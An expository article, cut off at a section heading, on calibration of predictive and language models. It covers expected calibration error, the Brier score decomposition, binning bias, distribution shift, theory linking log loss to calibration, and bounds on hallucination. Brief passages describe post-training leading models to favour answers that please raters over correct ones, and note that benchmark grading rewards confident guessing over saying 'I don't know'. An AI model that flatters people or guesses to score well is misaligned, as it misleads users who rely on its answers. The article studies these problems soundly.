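# Calibration of predictive models and whether their internal representations track the truth

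## What calibration measures and what it leaves out

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain. Calibration also applies to any predictive model, meaning any system that uses an input to assign a probability to an outcome, such as a diagnostic program or a language model that answers questions. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a medical example in which about 70% of the patients to whom a system assigns a 70% probability of a disease should have it. Atmospheric scientists developed many of the methods for checking calibration, and machine-learning researchers later adopted them.

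Calibration compares a model's predicted probabilities with outcomes, so it does not measure how the model computes those probabilities. A well-calibrated model's computation may depend on the facts that determine the outcome, or only on something that usually accompanies those facts in the data.

### Confidence and calibration error

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer. For an image classifier, it is normally the highest probability the model assigns to any label. For a language model, researchers obtain it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, from how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, or from a number it writes when asked for its confidence.

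Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration with three quantities: the model's answer Ŷ, the correct answer Y and the confidence P̂. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model is calibrated if, of all the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p is correct. When there are more than two possible outcomes, this condition covers only the model's top answer. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnostic system that assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. A doctor needs the 10% to be trustworthy too, so the paper defines a further calibration error that averages over every class.

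The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts n forecasts into M groups of similar confidence, known as bins, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts nₘ in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

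For example, a model might make 100 forecasts, 60 with a probability of 0.9 and 40 with a probability of 0.6. If 48 of the 60 come true, their frequency is 0.8, and if 24 of the 40 come true, their frequency is 0.6. The gaps between probability and frequency are then 0.1 and 0. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the forecasts gives ECE = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. In the example, the point at (0.6, 0.6) is on the diagonal and the point at (0.9, 0.8) is below it, which indicates overconfidence. Guo and colleagues used such diagrams to compare an image classifier designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network from 2016. The older network stayed close to the diagonal, while the newer one was more accurate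 but had confidence well above its accuracy. They also note that the diagram doesn't show how many forecasts are in each bin, so a large gap may be based on only a few cases.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

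A lower Brier score is better. In the example, each of the 48 successes predicted at 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, and each of the 12 failures has a squared error of 0.81. At 0.6, the squared error is 0.16 for each of the 24 successes and 0.36 for each of the 16 failures. These errors sum to 19.8, and dividing by the 100 predictions gives a Brier score of 0.198.

This score is useful because a forecaster cannot expect to improve it by misreporting. Suppose an event has probability q and the forecaster reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero only when p = q. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual probabilities, and strictly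 proper if every other report has a worse one. Some natural-looking scores are not proper, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Under that score, a forecaster who believes in a 70% chance expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1, and so has a reason to exaggerate. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper and is the standard loss for training neural networks.

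In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms. Let the forecasts take K distinct values, with nₖ forecasts at the value pₖ and an observed frequency oₖ among them, and let ō be the frequency of the event over all cases. Then

$$B = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k - p_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

The first sum is reliability, the squared counterpart of the calibration gap. Despite its name, a smaller value is better. The second sum is resolution, which measures how much the event's frequency varies between groups of cases given different forecasts. The last term is uncertainty, which depends only on how common the event is. In the example, ō = 0.72. Reliability is 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006, resolution is 0.6 × 0.08² + 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.0096, and uncertainty is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The Brier score is therefore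 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.198.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same terms more simply and makes them easier to interpret. It scores two more forecasters on the same cases. The first forecasts the observed frequency of each group (here 0.8 instead of 0.9), and the second always forecasts the overall frequency, 0.72. Reliability is how much the original forecaster's Brier score would fall if it used the observed group frequencies, 0.198 − 0.192. Resolution is how much lower the first added forecaster's score is than the second's, 0.2016 − 0.192.

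| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.006 | 0.0096 | 0.62 |
| Corrected (0.8 and 0.6) | 0 | 0.192 | 0 | 0.0096 | 0.62 |
| Constant (always 0.72) | 0 | 0.2016 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A forecaster that always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one case from another. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a set that is half dogs and half cats. The model is calibrated but of little use. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the aim of forecasting as maximizing sharpness (concentrating probability on few outcomes) subject to calibration. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that a statistical correction can in principle always restore reliability (calibration) but cannot improve resolution (the ability to tell cases apart).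 Recalibration is one such correction, which adjusts a finished model's confidences with a function fitted on labelled examples.

AUROC measures the ability to rank cases and nothing else. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true item has a higher score s than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{true}} > s_{\text{false}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{true}} = s_{\text{false}})$$

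An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The example has 72 × 28 = 2,016 pairs of one true and one false item. The true item has the higher score in 768 pairs and ties in 960. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (768 + 480) / 2,016 = 0.62. Halving every confidence would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

ECE and the Brier score can each mislead when used alone. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. A model that is right 97% of the time and always outputs 0.99 has an ECE of 0.02, but its confidence can't be used to tell which 3% of its answers are wrong. Comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions can hide poor calibration, because the score's uncertainty term shrinks as answers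 become uniformly right or uniformly wrong. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that the language model LLaMA-3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, about 0.42, but its Chinese Brier score, about 0.196, was nearly the best outside English. Most of the Chinese answers were wrong, and middling confidence adds little squared error when nearly all answers are wrong. The paper advises against interpreting either number where accuracy is at or below chance.

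### How ECE depends on the bins

The worked example has only two forecast values, so the grouping is obvious. Most models output a continuous range of values, so the choice of bins affects ECE. Suppose 50 forecasts are at 0.82 and 45 of them come true, while another 50 are at 0.88 and 40 come true. With bins of width 0.1, all 100 fall in the same bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, and ECE is 0. With bins of width 0.05, the two groups fall in separate bins, each with a gap of 0.08, and ECE is 0.08.

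Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this cancellation can lower the measured error but never raise it. For any choice of bins, and any model whose output varies continuously over the whole range from 0 to 1, they construct a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. For an image classifier they had recalibrated, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

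Finer bins hold fewer forecasts each, so chance alone can produce a larger gap between forecasts and outcomes. If a bin holds ten forecasts of 0.75, the share that come true can be 0.7 or 0.8 but not 0.75, so even a perfect forecaster shows a gap of at least 0.05. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 forecasts in each run and 15 bins of equal width. The ECE was systematically large even though the true error was zero. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. The bias can also lead researchers to choose the wrong recalibration method. Choosing by standard ECE gave the same result as choosing by a more careful estimate for only three of ten image classifiers, compared with seven for a less biased version of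 ECE that the paper proposes.

ECE depends even more on the choice of bins when language models state their confidence in round numbers, because most of the forecasts fall on a few values near the edges of bins. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, report the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice knowledge questions, as 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. Ten bins with equal numbers of answers in each gave 0.051 for the same answers. The preprint's text puts the change from 10 to 20 bins at about 13%, but these figures imply 24%, so the exact sizes should be treated with some caution. Bin choice does not always matter this much. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, LLaMA-3's calibration error outside English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for anything from 10 to 25 bins. Such stability is to be expected when the errors are large and mostly in one direction,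 because little then cancels out.

Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that, without assumptions about the data, every method of estimating the squared form of ECE is badly off on average for some distribution, however many samples one collects. Their own estimator uses no bins. It sorts the forecasts by confidence, multiplies each error (outcome minus forecast) by the error of its neighbour in the list, and averages the products. If neighbours tend to miss in the same direction, the average is positive. In expectation, this average never exceeds the true squared ECE, and it comes close unless the miscalibration swings up and down very rapidly as confidence changes. Small differences in published ECE values therefore mean little unless the bins and sample sizes match.

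### Outputs and internal states

A hypothetical network estimates from chest scans whether a patient has pneumonia. The hospital that supplied the data uses a portable scanner for half of its patients, mostly the sicker ones, so 80% of the portable scans and 20% of the others come from patients with the disease. A network that detects only the type of scanner, and outputs 0.8 for portable scans and 0.2 for the others, has an ECE of 0. It also has an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.16, well below the 0.25 of a constant forecast. Every measure described so far would look respectable, although nothing in the network's computation concerns the lungs. The scanner type is a proxy, a feature that correlates with the outcome but does not determine it.

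Conversely, a language model may give a wrong answer while its internal state still separates the true answer from the false one. This could arise from the training objective. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. If the text so far is a list of common misconceptions, the best prediction is another misconception, and the model can produce it whether or not its internal state marks the statement as false. Post-training, the later training on instructions, preferences or rewards that turns a base model into an assistant, changes which outputs the model favours, and the model may come to favour answers that please the people who rate them over correct answers.

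To study the internal state directly, researchers record activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. At each layer these form a long list, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to such points, using examples with known labels. In its simplest form it computes

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b),$$

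where a is the list of activations, w a list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w define a direction in the space. If true statements lie towards one end of a direction and false statements towards the other, researchers call it a truth direction.

A successful probe shows that the labels can be recovered from the activations on similar data, but not that the model's answer depends on the same information. The probe may also have learned a proxy for truth. If most of the false statements in the examples contained the word "not", a direction that tracks negation would look like one that tracks truth. Testing the probe on different material can expose this.

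### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or fit a system and the data it receives in use. Here, x is the input and y is the outcome.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of the inputs x but not the probability of y given x. Calibration can still fail under this shift, because it is an average over all cases that receive the same forecast. Suppose a model forecasts 0.7 for two equally large groups of patients, and the outcome occurs in 90% of one group and 50% of the other. The forecast is calibrated for the two groups combined, but if a clinic sees only the second group, the outcome occurs only half the time.

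Label shift changes how common an outcome is, but not the distribution of inputs within each outcome group. If a model calibrated where half of the patients are ill is moved to a clinic where 10% are, the odds of illness among patients with a forecast of 0.8 fall from 4:1 to 4:9, so only about 31% of them are ill. AUROC does not change, because the scores within the ill group and within the healthy group keep their distributions.

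The probability of y for the same x can also change, which is called concept shift. For example, the correct answer to a question about who holds an office changes when someone new is elected, and a model trained on older text cannot detect the change from the question alone.

Which label fits a case may depend on what counts as the input. Suppose a second hospital uses the portable scanner for everyone, and half of its patients have pneumonia. This is mainly a shift of the inputs for a network that examines the lungs, and its forecasts can stay calibrated. But for the network that detects only the scanner, the relation between input and disease has changed, because the chance of disease given a portable scan has fallen from 80% to 50%. It outputs 0.8 for every patient, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.3 and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

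## Theory: when training to predict makes confidence match accuracy

The network that detects only the type of scanner is calibrated because scanner type is a proxy for the disease. Over a long sequence, a forecaster can become calibrated without even a proxy, using only its own past forecasts and their outcomes.

### Calibration on any sequence

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the outcome before forecasting the next day. The forecaster is coherent if these probabilities obey the laws of probability, including the rules for updating on new information. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. The proof assumes nothing about the weather, so it holds even for a forecaster who is badly mistaken about it. Even if 80% of the maximum temperatures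 over many days were above the forecaster's median estimates, instead of the expected half, a coherent forecaster must still be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Dawid regarded this as a problem for the theory of coherence, because no realistic forecaster is so sure.

A forecaster can expect to be calibrated and still not be. Oakes (1985) proved, in a reply to Dawid, that no deterministic rule is calibrated on every possible sequence. For example, an opponent who can work out each forecast in advance could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The frequency of rain would then always differ from the forecast by at least 50 percentage points.

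Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising. On any sequence of events, the forecaster can make the gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies arbitrarily small. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a forecaster who announces 30% or 60% with equal probability. The opponent must choose the day's weather without seeing which number came up, so they can no longer ensure that every forecast is wrong.

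One proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who decides whether it rains, with a fixed number of days and a fixed grid of allowed forecasts such as 0%, 5% and 10%. If the forecaster knew the opponent's method, including any randomness in it, they could work out each day's chance of rain from the history so far and announce the nearest value on the grid. Over enough days, these forecasts would be close to calibrated. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every method the opponent might use. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that there is a single randomised method that does equally well against all of them and needs no model of the weather.

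Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of alternating rainy and dry days. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated, and so is one who correctly alternates between 100% and 0%. Dawid's theorem suggests the stricter check of testing calibration on a subset of days chosen from information available before each forecast. The constant 50% forecast fails this check on days that follow a dry day, because it always rains on those days. Later mathematical work showed that randomised forecasters can pass much stricter tests than overall calibration, although on this sequence they would have to learn the alternation from past outcomes to do so.

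A calibrated record of sequential forecasts is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the forecaster knows anything about the events. Foster and Vohra's forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, whereas a language model answering test questions usually gets no feedback between them. If the model is calibrated on new questions, that calibration must come from its training.

### Why log loss favours calibration

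Developers train a base model to minimise the logarithmic score, or log loss, on each next token of the training text. Suppose that a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 in many cases, and the event happens in 60% of them. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss when one uses natural logarithms). If it gave 0.6 instead, the loss would be about 0.673. The saving per case is

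$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats.}$$

The saving grows quickly with the size of the gap. A model that gave 0.8 to the same events could save about 0.105 nats per case by correcting its probability. Any miscalibrated probability leaves room for a lower loss, so we would expect training to remove at least the errors that are easy to correct.

Minimizing log loss on the training data does not guarantee calibration on new data. Developers also train image classifiers on log loss, yet the modern network that Guo and colleagues tested was clearly overconfident. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, attribute the difference between image classifiers and language models to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on text outside the training set and stop before it rises. Developers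 of image classifiers care more about the share of correct labels, and often keep training while the loss on new images rises.

### From the next token to the meaning of an answer

For a multiple-choice question, the answer is one token and its probability is the model's confidence. But a model asked an open question, such as what the capital of France is, might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so no single token probability expresses its confidence in Paris. There is no obvious reason why training on tokens would calibrate the combined probability of these answers.

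Nakkiran and colleagues begin by grouping answers with the same meaning. If p(z | x) is the probability that the model writes the answer z to the question x, the probability of group k is

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z \text{ in group } k} p(z \mid x).$$

The model's confidence c is the probability of its largest group, and its answer counts as correct if that group matches the reference answer. One estimates these probabilities by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often each meaning comes up. Calibration then has its usual definition, with c as the confidence.

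Nakkiran and colleagues then relate calibration to the log loss of whole answers. Suppose that the largest group has a probability of 0.7 on many questions but is correct on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every answer in that group by 0.643, then rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to 1, would lower the group's probability to 0.6. The relative probabilities of the different wordings would stay the same, and the loss would fall by the same 0.023 nats per question. They call a model locally loss-optimal if no change of this kind, with a multiplying factor that depends only on c, lowers its expected loss. They prove in Theorem 7 that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when it is locally loss-optimal.

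This is because the slope of the loss, at the point where one starts to change the factor, is the confidence c minus the accuracy. In the example the slope is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so reducing the factor lowers the loss. If the slope is zero at every confidence, no such change lowers the loss. The theorem holds for any model, any way of grouping answers and any set of questions. The paper also proves a version in which near-calibration corresponds to near-optimality.

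Theorem 7 does not show that training reaches this optimum. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that if a model could easily learn a change that lowers its loss, it would already have learned that change during pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. They state this assumption informally and do not prove it, but they cite an earlier theorem about neural networks in general as partial support. That theorem shows that if a small network can represent a set of changes, those changes would barely improve the best network in a family of slightly larger ones. Actual training may not find that best network, so the theorem does not prove the assumption. The assumption is weaker than it may sound, because it does not require the model to be optimal overall.

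A language model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris less likely as an answer it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards. The right adjustment depends on how likely each beginning is to lead to an answer in the Paris group. In the example with a confidence of 0.7, the model should multiply the probability of beginning with "Paris" by about 0.86 and that of beginning with "Rome" by about 1.33. If 70% of the answers that begin with "The" name Paris, the probability of "The" should stay the same, and the adjustment comes later in the sentence. To make these adjustments, and so to learn the change easily, the model needs access, while writing, to the probability that its answer will end up in the largest group.

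Nakkiran and colleagues prove in their Theorem 10 that a small, shallow circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from the original token probabilities, the confidence before writing begins, and the confidence after the words so far. The theorem shows only that a network can represent this circuit, and it is again a conjecture that training would find it. For their experiments, they simplify the condition and consider only whether the model can predict its distribution of answers from the question, before it writes the first token.

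The argument therefore combines a proved equivalence with two conjectured steps, each supported by a weaker theorem. If it holds, a base model that can predict its own answers should be calibrated on questions similar to its training data. A model that gives Paris 70% and Rome 30% meets this condition if it can predict those percentages, even if it can't identify the correct answer. Training on text then brings the percentages into line with how often each kind of answer is right, provided that the text usually gives right answers.

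### Tests on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two math datasets, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five worked examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, in math, a chain of thought. They sampled 50 responses per question and, where necessary, used another language model to group them by meaning. They measured calibration with a smoothed form of ECE that avoids hard bin edges.

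| Model | Direct answer (phrase or sentence) | Chain of thought on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Well calibrated in nearly all tests | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often miscalibrated, mostly overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

The base models were about equally well calibrated whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Their calibration error did not fall as accuracy rose, and even models with under 1 billion parameters were well calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that larger base models were better calibrated, so the effect of size may depend on how one measures confidence.

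To separate the effects of different kinds of post-training, the researchers compared the base model Mistral-7B with two models derived from it. One had further training on example conversations, still with log loss. The other had that training plus direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Only the DPO model was badly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because DPO does not use a proper scoring rule and so removes the reason to expect calibration. However, the theory does not predict overconfidence after DPO, so other measurements of post-trained models are needed to establish how general the overconfidence is.

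Chain-of-thought reasoning made the base models more accurate but underconfident. Suppose that 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but its confidence is only 0.6. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always correct, although its share of the attempts was often well below 100%. The theory allows for this because a model usually cannot predict what answer it will reach before it starts to reason, unless it has in effect already fixed the answer. The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately.

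Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition itself. For Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, they trained a small adapter, a set of weights added to the model, to predict the model's own distribution of final answers to GSM8K problems, right or wrong, from the question alone. For chain of thought, the adapter had to predict the final answer without writing out the reasoning. Across 15 combinations of model size and response style, calibration was worse where the adapter's predictions were further from the model's actual distribution of answers. Both errors were large only in the chain-of-thought runs and in the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

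This test is useful because it predicts calibration without needing the correct answers. But it covers only one model family and one set of problems, and much of the pattern comes from the difference between chain of thought and direct answers. Those differ in other ways too, so the correlation does not establish that the inability to predict the answer causes the miscalibration. The broader experiments cover only four sets of questions and measure confidence only by repeated sampling, so they do not show whether the confidence a model states as a number is calibrated. The theory also does not cover unusual questions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because those questions are not representative of the training text.

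### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

A calibrated language model can still state many falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that under certain conditions it must produce many hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that each training document contains no errors and at most one such fact, and that the model generates text without a prompt.

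Calibration here applies to the facts in the text. Among statements that a calibrated model generates with probability z, the average statement should make up a fraction z of naturally occurring text. Some facts in future text will not have appeared in the training data, so a calibrated model must assign some probability to new statements. The model cannot separate the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

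To estimate how much probability this is, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Imagine removing one fact at random from the training data and checking whether it still appears elsewhere. It does not if it appeared exactly once. The share of training facts that appear exactly once, M, therefore estimates how much of the next text will consist of unseen facts. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

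$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where F is the number of true facts, H the number of possible false ones and n the number of training documents. The paper's prose gives different constants (60 and 6) for the last two terms, so the form of the bound is more reliable than its exact numbers. The bound also assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

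If half of the posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. The theorem does not imply the same for well-known facts or arithmetic. It also does not explain invented references to articles, because most published articles are mentioned in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that such errors may have other causes, such as limited model capacity, and that better methods could reduce them.

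Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". They compare generating an answer with the easier task of classifying a given answer as valid or invalid. For the classification task, half of the examples are valid answers from the training distribution and half are random errors. One can turn any language model into a classifier for this task by labelling an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If e is the share of examples this classifier gets wrong, their Theorem 1 states that

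$$\text{error rate of generated answers} \;\ge\; 2e - \frac{V}{E} - \delta.$$

Here V is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, and E is the smallest number of possible errors. For birthdays in a fixed format, V is 2 (the correct date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of generated answers and the share of training answers to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the slope of the log loss when one scales all the probabilities above the threshold up or down. If δ is not zero, rescaling would lower the loss, so training should make δ small. This is Nakkiran and colleagues' reasoning applied to a single threshold.

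For arbitrary facts, Theorem 2 in the same preprint replaces the classification error with the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If this rate is 20% in a billion training examples about birthdays, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 19% minus δ. The preprint also proves that some calibrated model has an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be much higher. Theorem 1 also covers errors with other causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which contains one. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly, which suggests that the errors came from a limitation of DeepSeek-V3 and not from the data.

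In these theorems, calibration means that the model's distribution of outputs matches the distribution of the training text, which is narrower than the sense that matters to a person asking a question. If a base model has no information about someone's birthday, it may give each date a probability of about 1/365, which accurately reflects its ignorance. But it then writes one of those dates as a plain statement, and the reader can't see how low the probability was. If people in the training text usually give a date, a model that wrote "I don't know" would count as miscalibrated under these theorems, even though it would mislead nobody.

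### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when its confidence is low, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of language models discourage this. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model is 1% confident in its best guess, guessing has an expected score of 0.01 and abstaining scores 0. They prove that abstaining is never optimal under such grading, whatever probability the model assigns to each answer being correct. Of ten widely used tests they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for "I don't know", and possibly less than for a passable answer containing false statements.

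Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to grade accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence c that answers has an expected score of

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when c is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for 0.9. (For 0.75 it is 3 points, although the preprint prints 2.) A model with a confidence of 0.6 expects to gain 0.2 points by answering when the threshold is 0.5, but to lose 0.6 points when it is 0.75.

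A model's choice to answer or abstain at one threshold shows only whether its confidence c is above or below that threshold, but its choices across many thresholds locate c more precisely. Suppose we multiply each score by 1 − t and average over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. A model that answers whenever c exceeds t then receives c − c²/2 if its answer is correct and −c²/2 if it is wrong. Apart from a term that does not depend on c, this is minus half the Brier score. The rule therefore measures the same property as the Brier score, but uses decisions to answer or abstain instead of stated probabilities. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioural calibration" for the ability to make these decisions correctly at every threshold.

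Several national examinations have already penalised wrong answers. The preprint adds proposals to tell the model the threshold and to apply the rule to the main tests of ability, such as the programming test SWE-bench. If only specialised tests of hallucination penalise errors, a model that guesses will still score higher on most other tests than one that doesn't. Without a stated threshold, it is unclear how cautious a model should be, and no single model can be best for every possible penalty.

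Both papers reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, although Kalai and Vempala's title may suggest it and other writers have argued for it. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but its output does not match the distribution of ordinary text. The lower bound applies to base models that remain calibrated to that text, and post-training can move a model away from that calibration.

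OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the preprint for general readers, argues that improving accuracy will not eliminate hallucinations. Accuracy will never reach 100%, it says, because some real questions have no answer that a model could find. Web search helps with many questions, but under ordinary grading a model still gains by guessing when it finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Their scheme treats all errors as equally serious and counts a long biography with one false detail as a single error. It does not account for questions whose meaning depends on something the user left out, or for vaguer answers such as "sometime in autumn". The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, since the ideal penalty depends on the harm a wrong answer causes in each application. A more basic limitation is that, in the preprint, they argue from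 incentives and a survey of tests but do not train models under both grading rules to see whether the new one reduces hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The proposal also depends on whether models can apply a stated threshold to their own confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this with Gemma 27B. Without a stated threshold, the model tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%. When given a threshold, it abstained more often as the threshold rose or its confidence fell, but it gave its confidence too little weight. If the threshold rose by 10 percentage points, confidence had to rise by about 15 points to keep the model equally willing to answer, whereas under the proposed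 rule 10 would be enough.

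## Theory: when a predictor gains from representing what is true

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training on text may make a base model's confidence match its accuracy, but their argument does not require the model to represent which statements are true. Developers train such a model only to predict text, much of which is false, so some critics conclude that it cannot really know anything. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal does not determine how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they track the truth in some domains as a by-product. A text predictor might also track truth if doing so lowered its loss.

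### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest how representing truth could help a model predict text. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

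To test whether such a pattern is enough to produce a truth direction, they built artificial data in which each example has four tokens: a subject x, its attribute y, another subject x′ and its attribute y′, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). In a share ρ of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random, as in "France, Lima, Italy, Oslo". The first pair therefore indicates whether the second will be true.

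Suppose that a model has memorised all the correct attributes but ignores the first pair. Its best forecast for y′ gives g(x′) a probability of about ρ and spreads the rest evenly over the other attributes. At ρ = 0.99, this forecast is already calibrated, because g(x′) is the right prediction 99% of the time. A model that also uses the first pair can give g(x′) nearly 100% in true examples and spread its probability evenly in false ones. If there are many possible attributes, the average saving in log loss is close to

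$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho) \text{ bits,}$$

where a bit is the unit of log loss with base-2 logarithms. The saving is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 but only about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. In the second case, the model saves about 6.6 bits on each false example, but these are only 1% of the data, and it saves about 0.015 bits on each true one. The gain comes entirely from telling cases apart, since both forecasts are calibrated.

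### How a one-layer model separates true from false

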